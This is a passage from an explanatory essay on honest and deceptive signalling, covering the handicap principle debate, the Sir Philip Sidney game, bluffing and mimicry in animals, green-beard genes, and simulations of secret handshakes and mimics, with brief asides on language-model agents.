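In the third row of the table, honest senders lose nothing by signaling, and the types still separate because cheating would bring a loss. Nobody incurs that loss while everyone is honest. A guarantee can work like this. A seller that promises to pay 2.5 if its product breaks pays nothing if the product never does, while a seller of bad products would lose more on the promise than it gained in sales.

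Biologists took some time to see that this undermines Grafen's conclusion about waste. In 1995, Peter Hurd published a model in which honest signals cost nothing even though the parties' interests conflict. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom then found cost-free honest equilibria in the two standard games of costly signalling, Grafen's and Godfray's. They concluded in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (2001) that tests of the theory should not focus on the cost of honest signals to the animals that send them. In a later model, from *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (2023), an honest signal can benefit its sender even before anyone responds. In the table's terms, the honest sender's cost could be −0.5, and the types would still separate as long as the mimic's cost stayed above 2.

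Penn and Számadó use these results to argue that biologists should abandon the handicap principle. They say that Grafen misread his own model. His equations concern marginal costs, meaning what a male loses by advertising slightly more. He found that honest males bear a positive cost only because he separately assumed that the worst male bears none, which ruled out equilibria where signals have no cost or are beneficial. They also reject the word "waste" for a signal that gains a male more offspring than it loses him. They accept that many signals are both honest and costly, but find no evidence that the cost makes them honest.

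Számadó and colleagues propose replacing the handicap principle with a theory of trade-offs, in which gaining more of one thing means losing some of another, as when brighter feathers bring more mates but a shorter life. They argue that signals are honest when individuals in different condition face different trade-offs, so that strong animals do best by signalling more and weak ones by signalling less. In HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *Why are some animal and human signals honest, while others are deceptive?*, István Zachar says that dishonesty results when these different trade-offs "disappear or become identical". An animal close to death, for example, can exaggerate its display because it has little future left to lose.

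The theory's most direct test is *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (2022), an experiment with people. Számadó and his co-workers randomly made each sender "high" or "low" quality. The sender chose a weak or a strong signal to ask a receiver for a resource, and the receiver could grant or refuse it. The experimenters tested all nine combinations of two factors. For high-quality senders, the strong signal was expensive, was free or paid a bonus. Switching to the strong signal had no consequences, the same penalty for both types, or a heavier penalty for low-quality senders. Signals were honest when low-quality senders faced the heavier penalty, even where the strong signal paid high-quality senders a bonus. Making the strong signal expensive without that difference in penalties did not produce honesty.

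This is good evidence that expense is neither sufficient nor necessary for honesty. It is weaker evidence about animals, since the experimenters set the payoffs and the players could reason about them. In nature, the harm that dishonest signalling does to the signaller is hard to measure. *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* explains that if this harm rises steeply only when a signal becomes dishonest, honest begging can do little or no harm. Researchers might have to make chicks beg dishonestly to detect any harm, but well-fed chicks do not beg voluntarily. Drugs can make them beg more, but may also disturb the immune responses researchers want to measure.

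A low measured cost counts against Zahavi's claim that honest signals must be costly, but it doesn't show whether cheating would carry a steep cost. Számadó and colleagues predict that researchers will find trade-offs that keep signals honest in every honest communication system. Unless researchers can measure those trade-offs independently, they may infer one wherever they find honesty.

### What remains of Zahavi's claim

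Defenders of costly signalling accept much of the mathematics but define the theory more broadly. Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry argued in 2014 that its fundamental element is the potential cost of faking a signal. On this view, the theory covers both expensive honest signals and cheap ones that others enforce socially. Falk and colleagues wrote in 2025 that differences in either costs or benefits are "also known as handicap mechanisms". Under these definitions, the free honest signal in the table is an example of costly signalling.

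Grafen had made a related defence in 1990, suggesting that Zahavi mainly had in mind a model like Grafen's. Some of Zahavi's writing supports this. He proposed in 1977 that males adjust their displays to their condition and that good males lose less from the same display. He later wrote that a reliable signal is "more costly to a cheater than to an honest individual", which is close to the separation condition. Penn and Számadó regard this as a second hypothesis, which Grafen's model does support. They object to calling it the handicap principle because Zahavi never gave up his claims about waste and because his 1997 book discussed Grafen's models in only one sentence.

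The disagreement is partly about names, but the two ideas also make different predictions about a signal with the same high cost for both types and about a signal that is free to send honestly but costly to fake. The human experiment tested both cases, and the results favoured the revised theory. Experiments that only raise or lower a signal's cost are less informative, because raising it can also raise the cost of lying. *Maynard Smith revisited* treats the handicap principle as experimentally confirmed, citing blue jays that stayed honest when signals were costly and stopped when costs were low, but that result fits either explanation.

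Zahavi was right that receivers need a reason to trust a display, and his later statement about cheaters holds wherever costs keep signals honest. Honest senders may also have to bear a substantial cost when it can't be imposed on liars alone. In the entry-fee example, cooperators paid 4.5 because the fee had to be high enough to deter exploiters and no one could be exempted. But the cost to honest senders is a side effect of using a deterrent that can't single out liars. A deterrent that falls only on liars protects receivers just as well and leaves honest senders better off.

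### The Sir Philip Sidney game

Honest signals can harm the signaller so much that both sides would be better off without them. John Maynard Smith's Sir Philip Sidney game shows how this can happen. He named it after an Elizabethan soldier and poet who, dying on the battlefield, is said to have given his water to another wounded man because he thought the man needed it more.

One player, say a parent bird, has food that it can keep or give to a chick. The parent's payoff is 1 if it keeps the food and 1 − *d* if it gives it away. The chick's payoff is 1 if it gets the food. Otherwise, its payoff is 1 − *a* when it is hungry and 1 − *b* when it is healthy and well fed, where *a* is larger than *b*. Crying lowers the chick's payoff by *c* whether or not it gets the food. Because the two are related, each also counts the other's payoff as part of its own, multiplied by their relatedness *r*.

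Let *r* = 0.5, *d* = 0.3, *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.4. Feeding a hungry chick is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the parent, more than the 0.3 it gives up. Feeding a well-fed chick is worth only 0.2, so the parent would rather refuse. The well-fed chick still wants the food, since it would gain 0.4 and lose only 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 through its parent's loss. It will therefore cry falsely unless it loses at least 0.25 by crying. A hungry chick would gain a net 0.65 from the food, so it still benefits from crying if it loses 0.25 by doing so. Honest crying is therefore stable at that level of loss.

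Now suppose the chick is hungry 60% of the time. Without signals, the parent gets slightly more from always feeding it (1.2) than from never feeding it (1.18). The table shows the average totals, including each bird's share in the other's payoff.

| Arrangement | Parent | Chick |
|---|---|---|
| No signals, parent always gives food | 1.2 | 1.35 |
| Honest crying that costs any chick 0.25 | 1.165 | 1.1 |
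| Honest crying that costs only well-fed chicks 0.25 | 1.24 | 1.25 |

When chicks cry honestly at the full cost, the parent never wastes food on a well-fed chick, yet both birds do worse than in silence. The information is worth less to the parent than its share in the hungry chick's cost of crying. Bergstrom and Lachmann, in *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?*, proved that such cases exist whether need takes two values or varies continuously. They also doubted that evolution would easily lead from silence to signalling that leaves everyone worse off.

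If crying is free for hungry chicks, the parent does better than it would without signals, but the chick does worse, because without signals it gets food even when it does not need it. So removing the waste does not guarantee that both sides gain from honesty. Honest begging also need not have one particular cost. Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019), in *One problem, too many solutions*, showed that earlier models predicted a single cost only because they assumed that the cost of begging did not depend on the chick's condition.

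An experimenter who measured only how truthful signals were would count the costly crying as a success, even though it leaves both birds worse off. Two cooperators could also end up worse off if they used a lot of resources to reassure each other when they would have cooperated anyway.

### Four ways to keep a signal honest

In Spence's and Grafen's models, signals stay honest because sending the same signal burdens a liar more than an honest sender. Signals can also be honest because nobody can fake them, because others punish liars, or because the sender doesn't want to lie.

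Signals that are physically impossible to fake are called indices. A stag's deep roar, for instance, may reveal its size if only a long vocal tract can produce it. In practice it is hard to tell whether an animal cannot fake a signal or would merely lose too much by doing so. Penn and Számadó report that Biernaskie and colleagues treat the two as ends of a continuum, and Számadó and colleagues add that a constraint needs its own evolutionary explanation, since cheats would gain by escaping it. An index can show that a partner is large or fast, but an exploiter may be both, and there is no obvious physical trait that an agent has only if it intends to cooperate.

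Punishment can deter lying even when the signal itself takes no effort to send. Magnus Enquist showed this in 1985 with a model in which weak and strong animals compete for a resource and any of them can claim to be strong. Suppose the resource is worth 2. Two weak animals that admit their weakness get 1 each on average, while a weak animal that admits its weakness to a strong one retreats with nothing. A weak animal that claims to be strong gets 2 from a weak rival, but a strong rival attacks it and inflicts an injury worth 3. Bluffing therefore gains 1 against weak rivals and loses 3 against strong ones. It is the better strategy if fewer than a quarter of rivals are strong, so honesty in this model depends on how often a liar meets a rival strong enough to punish it.

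When punishment relies on observers, its effect depends on how accurately they identify liars. If they catch a quarter of liars, wrongly accuse one honest sender in twenty, and impose a penalty of 10, the expected penalty is 2.5 for lying and 0.5 for honest signalling, the same as in the first row of the table of costs. Better detection would allow a lower penalty, and fewer false accusations would bring the honest sender's expected penalty closer to zero. But an exploiter that can disappear before anyone checks its claim faces little expected penalty, however severe the official one.

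Signals can be honest without a penalty when the signaller and receiver have a common interest. In the Sidney game, if food were worth only 0.1 to a well-fed chick, the chick would lose more by taking it (0.15, through its parent's loss) than it gained, so it would not cry even if crying carried no penalty. Where interests overlap only partly, vaguer signals can remain honest, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. Bergstrom and Lachmann later described penalty-free signals between relatives in which one signal covers several levels of need.

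Unrelated individuals can also have enough interest in common. *The Peacock, the Sparrow, and the Evolution of Human Language* (Bergstrom, Antia and colleagues, 2001) argues that language can evolve among speakers whose interests do not coincide. In the model in *Cheap talk when interests conflict*, cheap signals evolve despite conflicting interests, and even without any interest in coordination, if the same individuals meet repeatedly.

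## Bluffing and mimicry in animals

A signal can survive even if the safeguards against lying are imperfect. *When honesty and cheating pay off* lists dishonest signals in organisms from microbes to humans. In a few species, biologists have counted how often the deception works.

### Threats from animals that cannot fight

Mantis shrimps are small crustaceans that compete for cavities to live in in shallow tropical seas. They fight with a pair of clubbed limbs that can crack a crab's shell. A resident warns off an intruder by leaning out of its cavity and spreading these limbs. But after a mantis shrimp moults, its new shell stays soft for four to ten days. During that time, the shrimp cannot hurt a hard-shelled rival, and the rival could easily kill it.

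In 1983, Rick Steger and Roy Caldwell tested how newly moulted mantis shrimp respond to intruders. As Mykietiak (2010) recounts in *Best Annotated Bibliography 2009*, they let a mantis shrimp settle in a cavity in a small arena and then put in a hard-shelled intruder. Newly moulted residents spread their limbs in 15 of 17 trials, compared with 4 of 19 for hard-shelled residents, which tended to attack. If the intruder ignored this bluff, the newly moulted resident always fled.

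The animals that could not carry out the threat therefore made it most often. Eldridge Adams, who watched hundreds of confrontations in Panama, said in a University of Rochester announcement that even so, these threats often drive opponents off.

An intruder that cannot tell whether a resident is newly moulted and soft may be right to retreat from a threat. Suppose the cavity is worth 2 to the intruder and an injury is worth −3. If a share *s* of threats are bluffs, attacking yields 2*s* − 3(1 − *s*) on average, which is positive only when *s* is above 60%. At the threat rates Steger and Caldwell observed, about a third of threats would be bluffs if one resident in ten were newly moulted. Bluffs would exceed 60% of threats only if more than about a quarter of residents were newly moulted.

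A bluff's success depends on how common bluffs are, which biologists call frequency dependence. While bluffs are rare, receivers do best to take threats seriously, so bluffers benefit. As bluffs spread, receivers lose more by giving way, so they start to test or ignore threats, and bluffers benefit less.

Many biologists expected this process to destroy any signal that weak animals often faked. Adams and Michael Mesterton-Gibbons built a mathematical model in which the signal survives even though some animals bluff successfully. Adams compares the contest to draw poker, where players know only their own hand and raising on a weak one can be the best move. In the model in *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks*, by contrast, plants can gain by falsely warning their neighbours of an attack, but false warnings do not last because the neighbours evolve to ignore warnings.

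The risk of exposure also affects bluffing. *Crabs will fake it to avoid a fight, research finds* (2012) reports that more male fiddler crabs bluff in fights when they are less likely to get caught. *Mantis shrimp found to spar safely with deadly weapons* (2015) describes contests between mantis shrimps of equal size. The researchers expected the display to settle most contests and to indicate how hard an animal could strike, but the results contradicted both expectations. The rivals also ritually struck each other's tailplates. An intruder that started such an exchange would probably expose a soft-shelled bluffer quickly, at some risk to itself if the resident's shell turned out to be hard.

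### Wasps that attack a false face

In some species, rivals may punish a false signal as well as disbelieve it. The best-known example is the paper wasp *Polistes dominulus*, whose females have black spots on their yellow faces and fight over who will rule the nest. Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale reported in 2004 that females with more "broken" patterns, meaning more spots with wavier edges, tended to be larger and to rank higher. They also painted some wasps' faces to make the pattern more or less broken, according to Science News' *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots*. Paint that preserved a wasp's natural pattern did not aggravate fights.

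*Paper wasps punish peers for misrepresenting their might* (2010) describes a later experiment by Tibbetts and Amanda Izzo. They gave weak wasps the face of a strong one, a hormone that promotes aggression, or both, and watched each wasp for two hours with an unaltered rival it had never met.

| Face | Behaviour | How the rival responded |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (painted) | Weak | With more aggression than the other groups received |
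| Weak | Strong (hormone) | With little aggression, but it refused to submit |
| Strong (painted) | Strong (hormone) | It rarely picked on the wasp |

The first and third groups both had false faces, but rivals punished only the first, so they must have been reacting to the mismatch between face and behaviour. A wasp that fights a rival which looks strong but acts weak can reach a higher rank than if it had trusted the face, so this punishment doesn't require any concern for the group.

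Similar punishment occurs in a cooperative fish. In *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal*, researchers darkened the facial stripes of some fish and lightened those of others. Fish with darkened stripes received 2.6 times as much aggression as controls, and fish with lightened stripes received 1.5 times as much.

Evidence for the wasp signal comes from North America, which the species invaded recently, and tests in its native Europe have failed to find it. Green, Leadbeater and colleagues (2013), in *Clypeal patterning in the paper wasp Polistes dominulus*, marked 3,133 nest-founding females in southern Spain and followed samples of them. Among 252 females in shared nests, the average correlation between the brokenness of the facial pattern and number of offspring was only 0.03. Brokenness did not predict rank among 97 females or survival among 118. Among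 the spotted females, smaller ones even had more broken patterns.

Those correlations come from the wild, where much else affects a wasp's success, but a controlled test in Italy produced consistent results. Branconi, Baracchi and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the signal value of clypeal black patterning in an Italian population*, presented wasps with odourless lures that had different facial patterns, some guarding food and others at the wasps' own nests. The researchers found no sign in either setting that the wasps used the patterns to judge a rival.

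The American findings may still be correct for American wasps, since *Geographic Variation in the Status Signals of Polistes dominulus Paper Wasps* found that facial patterns differ substantially across six populations. But the findings are weak evidence that punishment generally keeps easily produced signals honest. They also concern fighting ability, which a rival can test by starting a fight, whereas an exploiter may give no sign that it intends to defect until it has already defected and gained from it.

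### Fireflies that answer for another species

Male fireflies of many American species flash as they fly, and females answer from a perch. Predatory females of the genus *Photuris* also answer, often by imitating females of the male's own species, and eat the males they catch. A male cannot protect himself by ignoring all answers, because he would never find a mate.

*Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males* (Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues, 2024) measured how well this works in a Mexican forest. In 83 of 92 observations of predatory females, the female exchanged signals with at least one male. The more exchanges a female had, the more males came within five centimetres of her, close enough for an attack (correlation 0.65). Only 9 observations ended in a capture, though the true rate may be higher because the observers probably missed some females that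 caught a male early in the night. James Lloyd's earlier field counts for another *Photuris* species ranged from 4% to 54%, depending on the prey.

Wariness may explain many of the escapes. Males often stayed in the air within a metre of the predator for several minutes, exchanging flashes without coming closer, then suddenly dropped when she approached. They fly more directly to females of their own species, so they seem to notice that something is wrong, though not early enough to stay away. This caution takes time and energy and makes males miss chances to mate.

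Maquitico and colleagues suggest that prey evolve better defences because they have more at stake. Biologists call this the life–dinner principle, because a predator that fails loses only a meal, while its prey can lose its life. If the same reasoning applied to agents, detection would improve faster than deception wherever victims had more to lose than deceivers had to gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the stakes are reversed, since the exploiter gains 4 from a successful lie and the victim loses only 1.

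### Drongos that change their call

The fork-tailed drongo is an African bird that steals food by raising false alarms. In *Flexible alarm mimicry in drongos*, Flower (2014) studied 64 wild drongos in the Kalahari Desert. Drongos follow other foraging animals, including meerkats and birds called pied babblers, and give genuine alarms when they see a predator. With a drongo on watch, these animals can spend less time looking out for danger and find more food. But when one of them finds something large to eat, the drongo may give a false alarm and take the food that the animal drops as it flees. Theft provides 23% of the drongos' food by weight.

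An animal can benefit from responding to alarms even when most of them are false. Suppose a babbler loses 1 unit of food by fleeing, and loses the equivalent of 10 units on average by ignoring a real predator. Fleeing is then worthwhile as long as more than a tenth of alarms are genuine. In the first Stag Hunt, the threshold was one third. A receiver should tolerate more lies when it has more to lose by ignoring an honest signal.

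Babblers become less responsive to a call they hear repeatedly. Flower played three alarm calls, 20 minutes apart, to each of 22 babblers that had been given food. The babblers' response became shorter when all three calls were the same type, but when the third call was a new type, they stayed away from their food as long as before. In a separate test, 20 babblers responded for longer to mimicked alarms than to the drongo's own alarm, whether the drongo was copying a babbler or a starling.

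Each drongo uses between 9 and 32 types of alarm call. Researchers have recorded 51 types in false alarms, and 45 of them are copies of other species' calls. When drongos tried again to steal from the same target, they changed their call in about 74% of the 151 attempts Flower observed. They were more likely to change it if the last attempt had failed, and changing it after a failure made the next theft more likely to succeed.

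A drongo partly escapes frequency dependence by changing calls, because its victims discount each type of call separately. This may not work indefinitely. Flower notes that victims might come to distrust all of a drongo's calls, and that species able to recognise individuals could judge the caller by its record rather than judge each call. Drongos that could disguise their identity would then have an advantage.

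The drongo resembles a software agent more closely than the other animals do, because it adjusts between one theft and the next. A firefly's flash code and a wasp's facial markings change mainly over generations, and receivers evolve alongside them. The persistence of such signals is good evidence that honesty can be stable with some cheating, but it is little evidence about senders that can revise a message within one conversation. Even the drongo chooses from a limited set of calls, while an agent built on a language model can write a new message for each partner and reword it after every reply. Its partner may adapt just as quickly, and the animal cases don't show which would adapt faster.

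These studies also do not measure the payoff gap. Flower timed how long babblers stayed away from their food, but did not compare how babblers and drongos fared with and without alarm calls.

### Green beards and false beards

A cooperator would benefit more from a signal that identified other cooperators than from the signals of strength, danger or readiness to mate described so far. The biologist Bill Hamilton imagined a gene that would provide such a signal, and Richard Dawkins later illustrated the idea with a green beard. According to *Selfish genetic elements*, a green-beard gene, or a set of closely linked genes, gives its bearers a visible mark, enables them to recognise the mark in others, and makes them help anyone who has it. The bearers need not be close relatives, because the gene spreads when they help others who carry copies of it.

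This arrangement is vulnerable to false beards, individuals that have the mark but do not help. Suppose individuals meet at random, and helping lowers an individual's fitness by 1 while being helped raises it by 3. Half of the population are true green beards, a tenth are false beards, and the rest have no beard. A true green beard receives help in half of its meetings and gives it in 60% of them, so it gains an average of 3 × 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.9 per meeting. A false beard receives the same help but gives none, so it gains 1.5, and an individual without a beard gains nothing.

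In this example, true green beards do better than individuals with no beard, but false beards do better still. Once false beards outnumber true ones by more than two to one, the true ones do worse than individuals with no beard. *Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects* therefore predicts that natural selection will favour such cheats and that green beards will be rare. A green beard can last only if it is hard to have the beard without also helping.

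In brewer's yeast, the mark of a cooperator is nearly the same thing as the help it gives. A gene called *FLO1* makes cells stick together in clumps, and Smukalla and colleagues identified it as a green beard in 2008. According to *FLO11, a Developmental Gene Conferring Impressive Adaptive Plasticity to the Yeast*, the clumps shield cells from stressful conditions and exclude cells that lack a working *FLO1*. The stickiness that gets a cell into the clump also helps hold the clump together, so a cell that avoided the effort of being sticky would lose its place.

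Wu and Han (2026), in *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast*, found a similar gene in a different yeast. Expressing this gene, *gsf2*, burdens a cell, but cells that express it preferentially stick to one another and protect each other from stress. The gene varies widely in natural populations, and its variants probably differ in how strongly they make cells clump. A cell might therefore partially cheat by contributing less than its neighbours while staying attached.

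In fire ants, the mark and the behaviour are easier to tell apart. *Current Status of a Model System* describes two kinds of colony that differ at a gene called *Gp-9*. Single-queen colonies contain only *B*-like variants, while colonies with several queens always include ants with *b*-like variants too. Laurent Keller and Kenneth Ross reported in 1998 that workers with the *b* variant kill queens that lack it, apparently identifying them by smell. This green beard helps its bearers by harming ants without it, a possibility that *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* also considers for tumours.

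An ant that had the right smell but did not join the killing would be a false beard. Such ants may be rare because *Gp-9* lies in a supergene, a stretch of chromosome whose genes are inherited together. *Biased social chromosome transmission in males of the fire ant Solenopsis invicta* notes that Hamilton predicted that a green beard might need "something like a supergene" to produce the mark, the recognition and the response together. Cheap talk has no such link between the signal and the sender's behaviour.

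## Simulated populations: cooperators find each other, then mimics arrive

Even without such a link, cooperators can recognise one another by a signal that nobody else sends yet. The economist Arthur Robson modelled this in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990) and called such a signal a secret handshake. His model uses evolutionary game theory, in which agents need not reason about each other. Each follows a fixed rule, and rules that earn more become more common over generations.

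### The secret handshake

Suppose a population plays the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and everyone hunts hare and earns 1. An agent that switched to stag alone would earn 0. Now a few mutants (agents with a new rule) start to send a signal that doesn't reduce their payoffs. They hunt stag with anyone who sends the same signal and hare with everyone else. A mutant that meets an ordinary hare hunter still earns 1, and two mutants that meet earn 5 each. If mutants make up a tenth of the population, they average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, while the hare hunters still earn 1. The mutants' share therefore grows, and their lead grows with it, until everyone hunts stag.

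In this new population, a mimic that sent the signal and then hunted hare would earn 3 while everyone else earned 5, so mimicry doesn't spread. Once the handshake is common, it needs no signaling cost or punishment to protect it. It is vulnerable only before then, when mimics earn more than handshakers if they make up more than two thirds of the agents sending the signal.

A handshake starts to spread among defectors in the Prisoner's Dilemma in the same way, because handshakers earn 3 from one another and 1 from everyone else. But in this game a mimic earns 5 from each handshaker it meets. The table shows the average payoffs during one rise and fall of the handshakers.

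| Population | Handshakers earn | Mimics earn | Defectors without the signal earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% handshakers, 90% defectors without the signal | 1.2 | – | 1 |
| 90% handshakers, 10% defectors without the signal | 2.8 | – | 1 |
| 80% handshakers, 20% mimics | 2.4 | 4.2 | – |
| 20% handshakers, 80% mimics | 0.6 | 1.8 | – |

Handshakers do better than the original defectors, but mimics always do better than handshakers. Once mimics outnumber handshakers by more than two to one, handshakers earn less than the payoff of 1 they would get if nobody signalled. Eventually everyone sends the signal and defects, much as false beards undermine cooperation based on a green beard.

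Robson concluded that a population playing the Prisoner's Dilemma once per meeting can reach the better outcome only temporarily, but that in the repeated game cooperation seems inevitable in the long run. Suppose there is an 80% chance of another round after each one, and handshakers cooperate with each other until somebody defects. Two handshakers then expect a total of 15 each, while two defectors expect 5 each. A mimic that defects against a handshaker from the start expects 9, which is less than it would get by cooperating, so the game has become a kind of Stag Hunt. As before, this works only if the mimic cannot leave after one round and find a new victim.

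Heller and Mohlin (2019) explain in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* that the handshake also works only if the existing agents either fail to see the new signal or have nothing to gain from seeing it. They credit Wärneryd and Schlag with pointing out two ways it can otherwise fail. If the population already uses every available signal, mutants have none left by which to recognise each other. The existing agents might also respond to an unfamiliar signal in a way that leaves its senders worse off than everyone else.

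### Cycles, and the supply of unused signals

After mimics cause cooperation to collapse in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators can start again with a different signal. Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied this cycle. Cooperators with a shared signal replace defectors, mimics replace those cooperators, and cooperators with a new signal replace the mimics. Sending a signal reduces the sender's payoff, but the reduction is the same for mimics and honest senders, so it doesn't stop the mimics.

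They calculated that as mutations become extremely rare, the population cooperates half the time on average. Each takeover then ends long before the next mutant appears, so the population spends nearly all its time either cooperating until a mimic appears or defecting until a new handshake appears. The share of time spent cooperating depends on the relative lengths of these two waits, so it is not always half. The journal version, *Cooperation, secret handshakes, and imitation in the prisoners' dilemma* (2001), claims only that cooperation occurs "a positive fraction of the time".

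Wiseman and Yilankaya also simulated populations with more frequent mutations and found that cooperation could last for long periods. Cooperation generally did better when mutual cooperation had a much higher payoff than mutual defection, and when betraying a cooperator gained little over cooperating. To their surprise, a larger reward for betrayal led to more cooperation in some cases.

Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms (2011), in *Co-evolution of pre-play signaling and cooperation*, modelled a finite population of agents whose signals had no meaning at first. The agents came to tell signals apart and respond differently to each. The researchers calculated how much time the population would spend in each state, and found that cooperative strategies did better when more signals were available.

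One possible reason is that with more signals available, a random mutant is less likely to hit on the one cooperators use and more likely to hit on an unused one. If mutants pick between two signals at random, half get the one a mimic needs and half get one that could start a new handshake. With ten signals, only a tenth get the mimic's signal and nine tenths get a different one.

Much of this advantage disappears if mimics can acquire the signal without guessing it. An agent that inherits its parents' handshake but stops cooperating is already a mimic, however many other signals there are. A software agent can also copy a phrase it has seen cooperators use.

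*Homophily, heterophily and the diversity of messages among decision-making individuals* (Ramazi, Riehl and Cao, 2018) proves that defectors eventually take over completely in the Prisoner's Dilemma, no matter how many messages exist, if at least a few unconditional defectors send each message at the start. This seems to contradict the benefit of more signals. The modeled population contains agents that always cooperate, agents that always defect, agents that cooperate only with senders of their own message, and agents that cooperate only with senders of other messages. It follows the replicator equations, under which a strategy's share grows if it earns more than the population's average and shrinks if it earns less.

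The two results start from different assumptions about mimics. The proof by Ramazi and colleagues requires every message to have some mimics from the beginning, and in its equations a rare strategy can never die out by chance. In a finite population, a signal can lose all its mimics, and cooperators can then use it again. Extra signals help cooperators only if some signals are free of mimics for a while.

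Ramazi and colleagues also found that cooperators tend to eliminate this variety. When every agent cooperates only with senders of its own message, the message that starts out most common drives out the others, because its senders meet the most partners who will cooperate with them. This is efficient while everyone is honest, but mimics then need to copy only one message.

Who meets whom can matter as much as the number of signals. In earlier simulations that Ramazi and colleagues review, agents that cooperated only with their own kind took over about 75% of a population arranged on a grid. In another simulation with four signals, where agents met at random, these selective cooperators made up 23% of the population and unconditional defectors made up 61%. Ramazi and colleagues suspect that even the 23% survived because of mutation or random encounters, since these agents could not survive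 under their own equations.

### A hundred signals at once

In the costly-signalling model by Abolhasani and colleagues, many signals can spread and decline at the same time. The model has 1,800 agents and 100 signals. Sending a signal reduces the sender's payoff by a fixed amount, drawn at random for each signal between 0 and 0.5. Each agent inherits a probability of sending each signal and a rule for whether to cooperate or defect with a partner that sends it.

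In each generation, the agents meet in random pairs, exchange signals and play a single game. Their offspring then replace them, and an agent that earned one more point than another leaves about 2.7 times as many offspring on average. Mutations are rare. In a typical generation, about two newborns become more likely to send a randomly chosen signal, and about two have ten of their 100 responses reset at random.

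The researchers ran this process for 100,000 generations in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and the Snowdrift game. Snowdrift is the game with the two drivers on the narrow road, where swerving counts as cooperation. Cooperation became almost universal in the Stag Hunt. In the other two games, it survived but did not take over. The most common result there was that one agent cooperated and the other defected. Mutual defection was also common, and mutual cooperation was comparatively rare.

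Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma seems to survive because selection has little effect on how agents respond to rare signals. Agents hardly ever meet a rare signal, so mutations can leave some of them set to cooperate with it. Agents that begin to send this signal receive cooperation, so the signal spreads. As it becomes common, defecting against it becomes more profitable, and cooperation with it declines. Senders then do better with some other rare signal. Mohammad Salahshour's *Evolution of costly signaling and partial cooperation* had described this process in an earlier version of the model, in which agents also took their own signal into account. In that version, close to half of all the responses on the agents' lists were cooperative.

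Each of these agents cooperates in response to some signals and defects in response to others, so none is a fixed cooperator or exploiter. Comparing agents that cooperate in a given match with agents that defect still shows the payoff gap. A cooperating agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma earns 3 if its partner also cooperates and 0 otherwise. If one-sided matches are more than four times as common as mutual cooperation, cooperating agents average less than the 1 that each agent would earn if all defected. Defecting agents average more than 1 as long as any of them meets a cooperating agent. So a population can sustain a good deal of cooperation even though its cooperating agents would be better off in a population without signals.

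Partial cooperation in Snowdrift is weak evidence for signalling for another reason. Without any signals, about a third of drivers would swerve anyway.

#### What makes a signal spread

Abolhasani and colleagues found that a signal's net return predicted its frequency better than its cost did, in all three games and across most of the settings they tried. The link between cost and frequency was especially weak when agents changed their signals very slowly or very quickly. When change was slow, established signals stayed in use whatever their cost, and when it was fast, mutation kept bringing costly signals back.

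The low limit on the points deducted for signaling probably contributed to this result. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner's cooperation is worth 3 points to an agent that cooperates and 4 to one that defects. The largest deduction is only 0.5 points, so a cooperator breaks even if its signal raises the chance of its partner cooperating by about 17 percentage points, and a defector by about 13. If signaling took away 2 or 3 points, the size of the deduction might matter much more.

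In the Stag Hunt, agents kept using the same few signals, which took little off their payoffs, because an agent has no reason to change a signal that brings it a partner for hunting stag. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift, the most common signals kept changing.

#### Neighbours

The researchers repeated the simulations with 1,600 agents on a 40 by 40 grid. Each agent played with its four nearest neighbours, and each place on the grid went to the offspring of its previous occupant or of one of those neighbours. Mutual cooperation became more common in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift, and mutual defection became less common. Agents on a grid mostly meet others that have inherited similar responses, so a local agreement about which signals deserve cooperation can last, and an exploiter from outside is less likely to send one of those signals. The increase in cooperation in Snowdrift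 contrasts with earlier research without signals, which found that a grid like this often reduces cooperation in that game.

In a further test, each pair played one of two games at random. When the games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift, the mix of games made little difference. When they were the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, cooperation was almost complete while the Stag Hunt was common and fell gradually as the Prisoner's Dilemma became more frequent. It fell more slowly on the grid.

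#### How much depends on the shelter for rare signals

Abolhasani and colleagues also wrote simplified equations that track only how common each signal is and how many agents cooperate with it. These reproduced the results for Snowdrift and the Stag Hunt, but cooperation died out in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, a cooperator always earns 1 + *x* less than a defector, where *x* is the average rate of cooperation.

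The researchers then added a bonus for sending rare signals and another for cooperating with agents that send them, and partial cooperation returned. But they chose the size of these bonuses separately for each game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the bonus for cooperating with a very rare signal was about 1.4 points, which is more than 1 + *x* whenever *x* is below 0.4. The equations therefore show that enough protection for rare signals would sustain cooperation, but not how much protection the simulated agents had. The researchers present the bonuses as a simplified stand-in for effects they did not derive.

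The protection that signals give cooperators also depends on how slowly agents adapt. Cooperation did best when responses mutated rarely and signals mutated at a moderate rate, so that useful responses lasted while new signals kept appearing. When selection was too strong, exploitative responses became more effective and mutual defection increased. Language-model agents can change their response to a new phrase after a single bad experience, without a mutation. That could shorten a signal's useful life, but it could also help cooperators abandon a signal once mimics have adopted it.

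### When deception has a price

Mimics in these models face no greater fitness penalty than honest senders. In Heller and Mohlin's model, agents' preferences and their ability to deceive evolve together. Each agent has preferences and a level of sophistication, and a higher level carries a larger fitness penalty. When two agents meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. If the deception succeeds, the deceiver sees the other's preferences and can make the other believe anything about the deceiver's next move. If it fails, or if both agents have the same level, each sees the other's true preferences.

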